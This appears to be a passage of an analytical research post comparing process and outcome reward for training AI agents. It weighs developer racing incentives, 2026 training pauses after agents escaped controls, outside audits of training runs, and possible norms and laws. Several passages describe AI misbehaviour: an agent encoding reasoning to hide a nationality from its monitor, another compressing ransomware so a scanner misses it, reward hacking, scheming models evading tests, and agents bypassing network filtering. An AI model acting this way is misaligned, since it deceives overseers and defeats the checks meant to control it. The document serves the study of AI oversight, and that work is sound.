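On the middle assumptions, repairs that lose 2 points beat outcome reward if they remove more than about 3% of the risk. To beat process reward too, they must remove more than about 32% (r below 0.68). Schemers cause half the risk on these assumptions, so repairs that do nothing about them must remove about 63% of the risk from reward-seekers. Judging by Gray Swan's lowest figures, that looks possible for cheating that a test can reveal. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

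### Does mixing combine the faults of both?

Another participant in the 2025 exchange thought process and outcome reward were worth exploring separately but bad to mix. The loan task illustrates the risk, since the agent learned to hide the nationality from its monitor. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid full-horizon reinforcement learning for any system trained with a monitor-like reward unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning.

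They give a more alarming example of an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner on outgoing code would catch this at first. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. The scanner then no longer works and the agent still profits from the attack, so the developer would have been better off with either reward alone.

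This fault arises only when a monitor scores a step and a later result also counts towards that step's reward. Splitting the two kinds of reward by task avoids it because no single episode contains both. A short horizon limits how far back a result counts. Penalties added to full-length outcome reward are the most vulnerable to the fault, which is a reason to prefer audits to penalties wherever the developer can find the flaw itself.

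A developer can still monitor outcome-rewarded tasks if it keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward. When Anthropic built a classifier to catch attempts to escape from its higher-risk training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. This precaution is probably imperfect, because if the classifier ends an episode early and the agent loses a reward it would have earned, training still favours whatever the classifier misses.

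Shah recalled a different objection from people at OpenAI. Many of them preferred outcome reward for safety reasons, because they didn't want training to put pressure on the chain of thought. An overseer can judge proposed actions without reading the chain of thought, so the developer can keep it out of the reward on process-rewarded tasks too.

Splitting the rewards by task still lets both kinds change the same network. A developer worried that behaviour learned from one reward will carry over to the other's tasks could train two models, one on approval to plan long projects and another on test results to do the short jobs the planner assigns. The planner would then never learn from a test score. The coding model might still cheat on its tests, but only in jobs short enough for someone to check.

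## What does a developer gain and lose by switching alone?

A developer without competitors could choose among these designs by comparing average losses, but a real developer has rivals whose agents may be just as dangerous. If it switches to process reward alone, it reduces only its own share of the danger but bears the full loss from its agents being weaker.

### Five developers facing the same danger

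Suppose five developers train agents on outcomes. They train in similar ways, so outcome reward is dangerous either for all of them or for none, and the chance that it is dangerous is 10%. If it is, each developer's agents cause the large harm with probability 0.2 under outcome reward and 0.08 under process reward, so r is still 0.4. Every developer loses D = 100 from the harm, whichever developer's agents cause it. A developer that switches to process reward loses c = 1.

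Switching would reduce a sole developer's expected harm by 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.08) × 100 = 1.2. That is more than 1, so the developer switches.

With five developers, the first to switch benefits only if none of the other four causes the harm. In the dangerous world, the chance that four developers using outcome reward all avoid it is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the first to switch avoids an expected harm of only 1.2 × 0.41 = 0.49. The benefit of switching grows as more developers switch, but it never reaches 1.

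| Developers already using process reward | Expected harm the next one avoids by switching | Net result after paying c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.86 | −0.14 |

So no developer switches, whatever it expects the others to do. Yet if all five switched, the probability of the harm would fall from 6.7% to 3.4%, and each developer would give up 1 unit to avoid 3.31 units of expected harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The first developer to switch reduces expected harm by 0.49 units for itself and for each of the other four, about 2.5 in total, but it has no reason to count the benefit to the others.

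The result depends heavily on the danger being shared. If each developer instead had its own separate 2% chance of causing the harm (0.8% under process reward), another developer would seldom cause it first. The first to switch would then avoid 1.11, and switching alone would be worthwhile. The result also depends on the number of developers. Once everyone had switched to process reward, the arrangement would be stable only with three or fewer developers, because the last to switch then avoids at least 1.02.

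The most important assumption is that each developer counts a loss of only D = 100. In the earlier example of a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about twice what the company would lose if it were ruined. The first developer would switch alone if D were above about 204. Counting everyone's losses put D at about 27,000, so a developer that gave other people's losses even 1% of the weight of its own would switch alone.

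### A market loss for whoever goes first

The example leaves out the buyers, investors and researchers who move to rivals with stronger agents. Let m be the extra loss this causes a developer while it is the only one using process reward. With c = 1, switching alone is already a loss, and m only makes it larger. The extra loss matters more when c is smaller.

Suppose better overseers reduce c to 0.3. Without m, every developer would switch, since even the first to switch avoids 0.49. If m is more than 0.19, no developer wants to switch first, although all would follow once a second had joined and m had disappeared. For the company in the earlier example, 0.19 is $5.7 billion, about 2% of what it expected its agents to earn over three years. So a fairly small loss of customers could prevent a change that all five developers want.

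The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that this loss will grow. If OpenAI pauses for a month now, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, it might do several months' worth in that month and get faster as it went. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's claim that its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose process-trained agents do its research more slowly.

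### How knowledge of rivals affects caution

In the five-developer example, a developer chooses between only two regimes, but models of technology races let each competitor choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

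Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it raises the risk of disaster by the same small amount. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en). With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If μ is 5 instead, capability matters more and reducing safety helps less, so the teams choose full safety.

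Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for five teams with μ = 5:

| What the teams know | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 17% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 39% | 22% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all five are weak. When capabilities are public, even strong teams take risks if a rival is close behind. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team could gain by cutting corners and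 overtaking it.

Frontier developers publish benchmark scores when they release models, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. But the bottom row assumes that the highest score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states in a race where a lead only improves the odds of winning. In the case plotted, the race is more dangerous when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, but only if small leads are quite decisive. At the crossover, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. When leads are less decisive than that, public knowledge makes the race safer, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less. Knowing nobody's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

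It isn't clear which side of that crossover the AI industry is on. Customers can switch when a better model comes out a few months later, which suggests that small leads are not decisive. If AI research becomes largely automated, small leads could become much more decisive.

Both models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster, while in the five-developer example anyone can. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices matter too, both states invest less in safety. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, both states' choices matter equally, and enmity is at its maximum, each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's choices matter, except where the benefits of full safety already outweighed its drawbacks. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection. For the same reason, the first of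 the five developers avoids 0.49 instead of 1.2.

### What rivals do when one developer holds back

In the five-developer example, developers respond to a switch only by switching themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The calibration starts with each spending 50% and a 75% chance of catastrophe, a scenario figure from the AI Futures Project. If one laboratory cuts its share almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, the risk would fall to 6%, so the lone laboratory achieves 27% of the possible reduction. If its rivals did not slow at all, the risk would fall to about 61%, and it would achieve about 20%.

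How rivals react depends on the size of the prize for winning the market, which Gan assumes is three times the value that each surviving laboratory keeps anyway. At that ratio, rivals don't react to a small slowdown but do slow in response to a large one. If the prize is smaller, they respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. The model is about the pace of research, not the reward regime, but the first of the five developers does no better, achieving 0.49/3.31, or about 15%, of the reduction in harm that all five could achieve together.

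A leader that slows down also lets others catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader's caution could then lead its rival to start taking risks sooner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which gives some support to the idea that position matters. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game was highly simplified, and its players were not companies with boards and regulators.

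Competition can also cancel out a safety improvement after everyone has adopted it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. If researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every company, each company can build a more powerful system for the same risk, and competition pushes it to do so until the systems are as dangerous as before. Economists call this risk compensation. It doesn't happen when companies already work at the limit of performance, because they can't use the added safety to go faster. An improvement therefore helps most when companies were careless to begin with, and small improvements may achieve little among companies that are already fairly careful.

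The five-developer example assumes no such compensation, which would reduce the 3.31 that each developer avoids when all of them switch.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI allowed for this kind of pressure in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of dangerous capability. Since April 2025, the framework has said that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the line. 80,000 Hours presents it as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does, but omits the conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

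The third condition is hard to meet. Suppose all five developers in the example use process reward. If one goes back to outcome reward, the probability of the harm rises from 3.4% to 4.3%, and if a second follows in response, it rises to 5.0%. Matching a careless rival always adds risk in this example, so the clause permits it only if OpenAI decides that the extra risk isn't meaningful. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

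Anthropic made a similar concession more openly. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to how the leading team behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public, because in both cases the size of the lead determines how cautious the developer can be.

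OpenAI and Anthropic then both paused some training within months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July.

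OpenAI paused again in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past network filtering and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Little is public about what developers lost through these pauses. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because of extra safety work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards. The clearest figure is for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to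 run the monitored models. OpenAI accepted this continuing overhead without any assurance that its rivals would do the same.

A two-week pause delays a developer much less than a 10% slowdown, which would add up to 3.6 months over three years. Neither company's pause changed whether its agents learn from outcomes. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments, extend monitoring and make its reward models better at detecting unsafe behaviour.

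The pauses are also weak evidence that developers will hold back voluntarily. OpenAI's framework already committed it to pause when a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the company had decided that Astra posed a risk at that level (Fortune, 2026). That commitment may have influenced its decision, although Anthropic had dropped its own and paused anyway. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action a little over a week before OpenAI's announcement, and asks how much this influenced the decision. Both companies had also just been embarrassed by their own agents. A developer deciding whether to adopt process reward against a danger that nobody has seen would face none of these pressures.

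### Reasons to go first anyway

A developer that is far enough ahead can give up some capability without losing first place. Racing models and Anthropic's revised policy both support this argument, but the lead has to be longer than the delay from switching, and a leader usually can't be sure how far ahead it is.

The events of 2026 show only that large developers can withstand a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paused at about the same time, so neither pause showed what happens to a company that stops while its main rival continues. These short pauses ended before the doubts about Astra were resolved. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers who ran the safety tests told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

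If the first developer's switch persuaded the other four to follow, it would avoid 3.31 instead of 0.49. With c = 1 and no market loss, going first would then be worthwhile if the chance of all four following were above about 18%. With a market loss of 1 for a developer that nobody follows, that threshold rises to about 39%, which is still not demanding.

But at c = 1 the other developers have no reason to copy, since even the last to switch avoids only 0.86. The first developer would have to show them that c is lower than they thought. If c turned out to be below about 0.57, the second developer would gain by switching even if it expected nobody else to follow, and each later one would gain more. A lone developer may therefore help most by publishing a careful measurement of c on long agent tasks.

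Some safety practices appear at several companies in quick succession. OpenAI built a monitor that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't rule out a problem. Two weeks after OpenAI described it, Anthropic announced its own classifier for escape attempts. Anthropic may have developed its tool independently, since it had had similar incidents. Monitoring is also easier to adopt than process reward, because it doesn't change what the agent learns. MONA has been public since early 2025, but the changes the two companies described in 2026 were mainly better graders, cleaner training environments and tighter security.

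Customers may prefer an agent that doesn't cheat, and regulators may be more lenient with its developer. With c = 1, the first of the five developers would switch if these benefits exceeded any market loss by more than 0.51. For the company in the example, 0.51 is about $15 billion, or 5% of its expected earnings.

OpenAI evidently thinks reliability is worth advertising. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date, but warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, so the added safety can inconvenience customers.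 Nolan describes both companies as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable product. There is no good test yet of whether the appeal of a more reliable model outweighs these drawbacks.

Even if customers reward reliability, they can reward only what they can see. An agent that fakes its test results will eventually annoy its users, which gives developers some commercial reason to reduce reward hacking. But customers would be as pleased with a schemer's work as with an honest agent's, so they would have no reason to pay more for a training method that made schemers less likely.

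## Could a shared or required norm change the choice?

In the five-developer example, no developer unilaterally switches to process reward, although all five would be better off if they all switched. A norm, whether an industry agreement or a law, could bring about that switch if it moved every developer at once, so that nobody lost customers by going first, and penalized any return to outcome reward. Penalizing a return is harder, because someone has to be able to tell which reward a developer is using.

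### How large a penalty would have to be

The first developer to switch to process reward ends up 0.51 units worse off. A penalty of slightly more than 0.51 for staying with outcome reward, if it were certain to be imposed, would therefore make that developer switch whatever it expected the others to do. For the company that values one unit at $30 billion, that is about $15 billion. A much smaller penalty would be enough for the last developer, which ends up only 0.14 units worse off once the other four have switched. With a penalty of 0.3, a developer switches if it expects at least three others to, and otherwise keeps outcome reward. So either all five would use process reward or none would, and a joint announcement that everyone believed might be enough to get them to switch.

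A common starting date removes the market loss from going first, but it gives each developer a new incentive to return secretly to outcome reward, because its agents would then be stronger than those of its four rivals. If that brought in extra business worth 0.5, the penalty needed to keep the last developer complying would rise from 0.14 to 0.64.

Penalties are also uncertain. If inspectors find one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 0.51/0.25, or about 2 units, to change the first developer's choice. That is about $61 billion, a fifth of what the company expects its agents to earn over three years. If inspectors also wrongly accuse one compliant developer in twenty, the threshold rises to 0.51/(0.25 − 0.05), or 2.55 units, and compliant developers lose 0.13 units on average. If inspectors caught three breaches in four and accused nobody wrongly, a fine of 0.68 units would be enough.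 Better inspection is therefore probably a more realistic way to enforce a norm than very large fines.

### What an inspector would have to see

A developer could declare that it uses process reward, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that such claims rest on private information that developers can't publish. It also describes developers' own alignment work as rushed, with no product reason to look for hidden scheming. It proposes that outsiders study how a model changed during training instead of only testing the finished version. A scheming model can evade tests of the finished version if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning, but an earlier checkpoint might scheme less skillfully or have reasoning that is easier to follow.

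Apollo Research describes three levels of access:

- **Checkpoint tests.** The evaluator tests intermediate versions of the model, either directly or by sending tests for the developer to run.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines the examples the model learned to imitate, the reinforcement learning environments, the reward models and the records of the agent's attempts.
- **Process reviews.** The developer hands over a log of what it saw go wrong during training and what it changed in response.

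To determine whether a developer rewards outcomes or process, an inspector needs the reward code, graders, environments and training logs. Checkpoint tests aren't enough, because two models trained differently may behave alike. One simple check would be to take a stored step, change the task's recorded result from a pass to a fail, and rerun the reward code. If the step's score changes, the developer is rewarding outcomes.

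A developer could pass this check and still comply in name only, by training the overseer on records of which steps had led to passing tests. A good overseer's approval should also predict success, so the inspector couldn't detect this by checking whether approval predicts success and would have to examine the overseer's training data.

A developer could get around a rule about reward in other ways. It could collect a hundred attempts at each task, keep those that passed the hidden tests and train the model to imitate them. It could train a second model on outcomes and have the first copy it. Or it could define a "step" as an afternoon's work and approve each step after seeing the results. A rule that covered only the variable called "reward" would miss most of this, so the rule would have to cover whatever decides which behaviour the model learns from.

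Sampling makes some breaches easy to catch. If a developer scores 1% of its episodes on results, an inspector who reads 300 random episodes has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But sampling can't catch a breach if the developer leaves that training run out of the records. To find missing runs, the inspector could compare the computing power the logs account for with the amount the developer's data centres used. So the chance of finding a breach depends more on whether the records are complete than on how many the inspector reads.

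Developers can legitimately object to opening their training records, because the contents are valuable to rivals. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a sentence or two, such as details of an algorithm. Developers can protect the first kind by keeping it on their own machines and limiting how much leaves. For the second, they must rely on confidentiality agreements, as companies already do with financial auditors. Apollo Research suggests starting with an assessment of an old training run, or of the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. It expects little delay to releases because assessments can run alongside training. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the proposal.

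### What OpenAI agreed to show outsiders

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length.

A six-person team from Apollo Research is working within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. The first, "Training did not incentivize subversion," is the closest that any of these assessments comes to the choice of reward. The others are that tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has promised Apollo checkpoints, relevant training data and records of its interventions during training, but the summary of this access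 doesn't name reward code or graders.

Even a clear answer to the first claim might not settle whether outcome reward is dangerous. Apollo Research's proposal separates local faults, such as one broken grader, from a general pressure towards subversion that builds up across hundreds of environments. A developer can repair a local fault and keep outcome reward, but the general pressure would be a reason to give it up. Apollo Research worries that developers' staff will be under pressure to conclude that the fault was local.

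The other three agreements are less relevant to the question. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms would probably let readers discover that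 something was missing, but not what. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most capable ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said the agreements fell well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. It also cites METR, which said in October that outside experiments should ideally have the same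 access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI said it fired them over how they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi thinks firing them for this could discourage other staff from speaking openly to the assessors. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

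Complete training records matter more than internal messages for checking a reward regime. But if a run were missing from the records, an inspector would most likely learn about it by talking to someone who had worked on it, and the agreements restrict those conversations. The assessments are a useful trial of how outsiders can work inside a laboratory, but they don't yet justify assuming that inspectors would find even one breach in four.

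### Two norms that safety researchers have already tried

Some safety researchers remember an earlier consensus that developers should prefer process reward to outcome reward. Shah disputed this in the 2025 forum exchange. He recalled that perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees were keen on process reward for safety reasons, and that many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome reward in order to protect the chain of thought. He thought there might have been such a consensus at Anthropic, which had made the case for process reward in a 2023 essay on its views about safety, but he doubted that process reward was central to the company's thinking. Another participant agreed, saying that some safety researchers had tried to resist outcome reward but most hadn't.

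This precedent is therefore weak evidence about whether developers would keep a norm of process reward, because they never had one. Nobody had defined which tasks such a norm would cover or what would count as a breach. Developers went on to train reasoning models on outcomes, and Shah noted some signs that they would extend this to long, loosely defined tasks.

The norm against grading the chain of thought has much wider support. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describe monitoring a model's reasoning as imperfect and the opportunity to do it as fragile. They recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of that reasoning. This is weaker than a ban, but OpenAI and Anthropic both treated their accidental grading of reasoning as a mistake to investigate and disclose.

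The norm of hiding a model's reasoning from graders probably did better because it is easier to keep. Hiding the reasoning seems to lose little capability, and a developer can check compliance by looking at what the grader receives. The developer also benefits, since its own staff use the reasoning to find faults. A norm of process reward would lack these advantages, because it might reduce capability by 10%, it is unclear exactly what counts as process reward, and most of the protection goes to other people.

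Even the easier norm has proved hard to verify from outside. Redwood Research could judge the effects of OpenAI's accident only from the evidence OpenAI supplied. Developers can also breach the norm gradually without grading any reasoning. For example, a developer might notice alarming thoughts, add training examples with more benign reasoning, and repeat this whenever alarming thoughts reappear. Apollo Research argues that after enough rounds this is hard to distinguish from training against the chain of thought directly. Each round may be reasonable, so only a log of all of them would reveal the pattern. Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is too much.

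The two norms can also conflict. Grading the chain of thought is one kind of process reward, so a rule telling developers to "reward the agent's steps, not its results" would allow it, and might even encourage it, because the written reasoning is the most convenient record of those steps. Grading the chain of thought is also the one practice with an r likely to be 1 or more, so a crude rule could leave models more dangerous than no rule.

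Under a safer rule, developers would score only proposed actions, hide the agent's reasoning from the overseer and keep later results out of the score. This would still leave a grey area, because an overseer may need the agent to explain an unusual step. An explanation written for approval isn't private reasoning, but training pressure on it might affect the reasoning behind it.

### What agreements and laws currently require

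None of the main agreements and laws considered here tells a developer which reward to use.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes a four-layer oversight framework that relies on self-regulation. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It commits the companies to independent assessments of their safety controls, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting that commitment. The accord could therefore help outsiders find out what reward a developer uses, but a developer that admitted to training on outcomes wouldn't breach it.

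The EU AI Act comes closer. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, so it already has a legal way to learn about the reward regime. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The act's voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among those risks but lets developers choose their own safeguards.

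The act's fines for these developers can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the limit is $3 billion. That is a fifth of the $15 billion needed to change the first developer's choice, even if detection were certain. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which could hurt a company far more than the fine.

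California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can count as such an incident. The law also protects whistleblowers, who might be best placed to reveal a hidden training run. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, far less than the amounts in the example.

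The state is also using older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed testing environment. The complaint also concerns oversight and misleading statements about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

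No court has ruled on California's allegations against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants remedies including court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. At that rate, a $61 billion fine would require more than 24 million violations. A court order to change how OpenAI develops its models could matter more, and might cover its training methods.

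The suit also suggests how a voluntary norm could gain legal force. One of its two claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers fraudulent business practices. If a developer publicly promised not to base rewards on results and secretly broke the promise, a state could argue that the developer had misled the public, though that risk might lead developers to promise less.

Competition law could make a shared norm legally risky. American and European law both restrict agreements between rivals that limit output or quality, and a pact among developers to train weaker agents could look like one. The developers could argue that the pact serves public safety, but they couldn't be sure of winning. They could ask the US Department of Justice in advance how it would view the plan, or persuade a government to impose the rule itself. Each developer could also announce its own policy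 without an agreement, although this would reassure rivals less.

Some developers will stay outside any agreement. Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice in 2025, and the White House Accord has no Chinese signatories. In the five-developer example, an agreement can be worthwhile even if not everyone joins. If four developers switch, each avoids 2.45 units of expected harm for a loss of 1. With three members, each would avoid 1.71, and with two, 1.06, which is barely more than the loss. If outsiders also took business worth 0.5 from each member, the agreement would need at least three members to be worthwhile. These figures assume outsiders are no more dangerous than members and don't speed up in response, so they are probably too favourable to an agreement.

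### Limiting capability instead of reward

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. According to Reuters, he expects that AI could help make fundamental advances in AI training as soon as 2027, and that progress might then move faster than work on monitoring and safety. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He did not specify a first limit or a date. Altman backed the proposal.

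The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that token is 4. If the probability is 1/2, the perplexity is 2. For a whole text, log-perplexity is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave each actual token, and perplexity is e raised to that average.

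The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures from Pachocki's post. On OpenAI's evaluation text, which comes from its internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.69 would give it about 50%. A small change in the measure can therefore accompany a large change in what models can do.

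One difficulty is that developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its perplexity per token is lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 80. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while one that splits it into 130 has a log-perplexity of 0.62. The second would seem to have passed a limit of 0.68 without being any better. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this wasn't hard. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens would give both models the same score. Developers would also need a shared evaluation text.

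A lower score doesn't always mean better answers, either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows for perplexity. Suppose each token has two candidates. One model always gives the right one a probability of 55%, so its first guess is always correct and its log-perplexity is 0.60. Another gives the right one 95% nine times out of ten and 5% the tenth time, so its first guess is wrong 10% of the time, but its log-perplexity is only 0.35. A regulator could therefore misjudge which of two models is more capable, although large differences between successive models are probably still informative.

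Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks perplexity would be easy to game, because developers could raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game. He would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

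For the choice of reward, the most serious objection to a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers reward agents later, during reinforcement learning. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although they are nearly three years apart, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Two developers could therefore stay within the same limit while one trained its agents on outcomes and the other on approval. A perplexity limit might even increase the pressure to use outcome reward, since a developer that isn't allowed to improve its base model has more reason to get as much as it can from reinforcement learning.

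Some people who want a common measure still support the proposal. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's evaluation text and the same tokens, so readers can compare the two companies' scores directly. Microsoft's statement supported OpenAI's openness but didn't commit Microsoft to a limit. Anthropic hadn't published a score, and thezvi suggests that legal restrictions following its stock market flotation may prevent it from doing so until mid-December.

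### Rules on method, results and pace

A rule could specify how developers must train their models, what those models must not do, or how fast development may go. The table gives an example of each.

| Type of rule | Example | What an inspector checks | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
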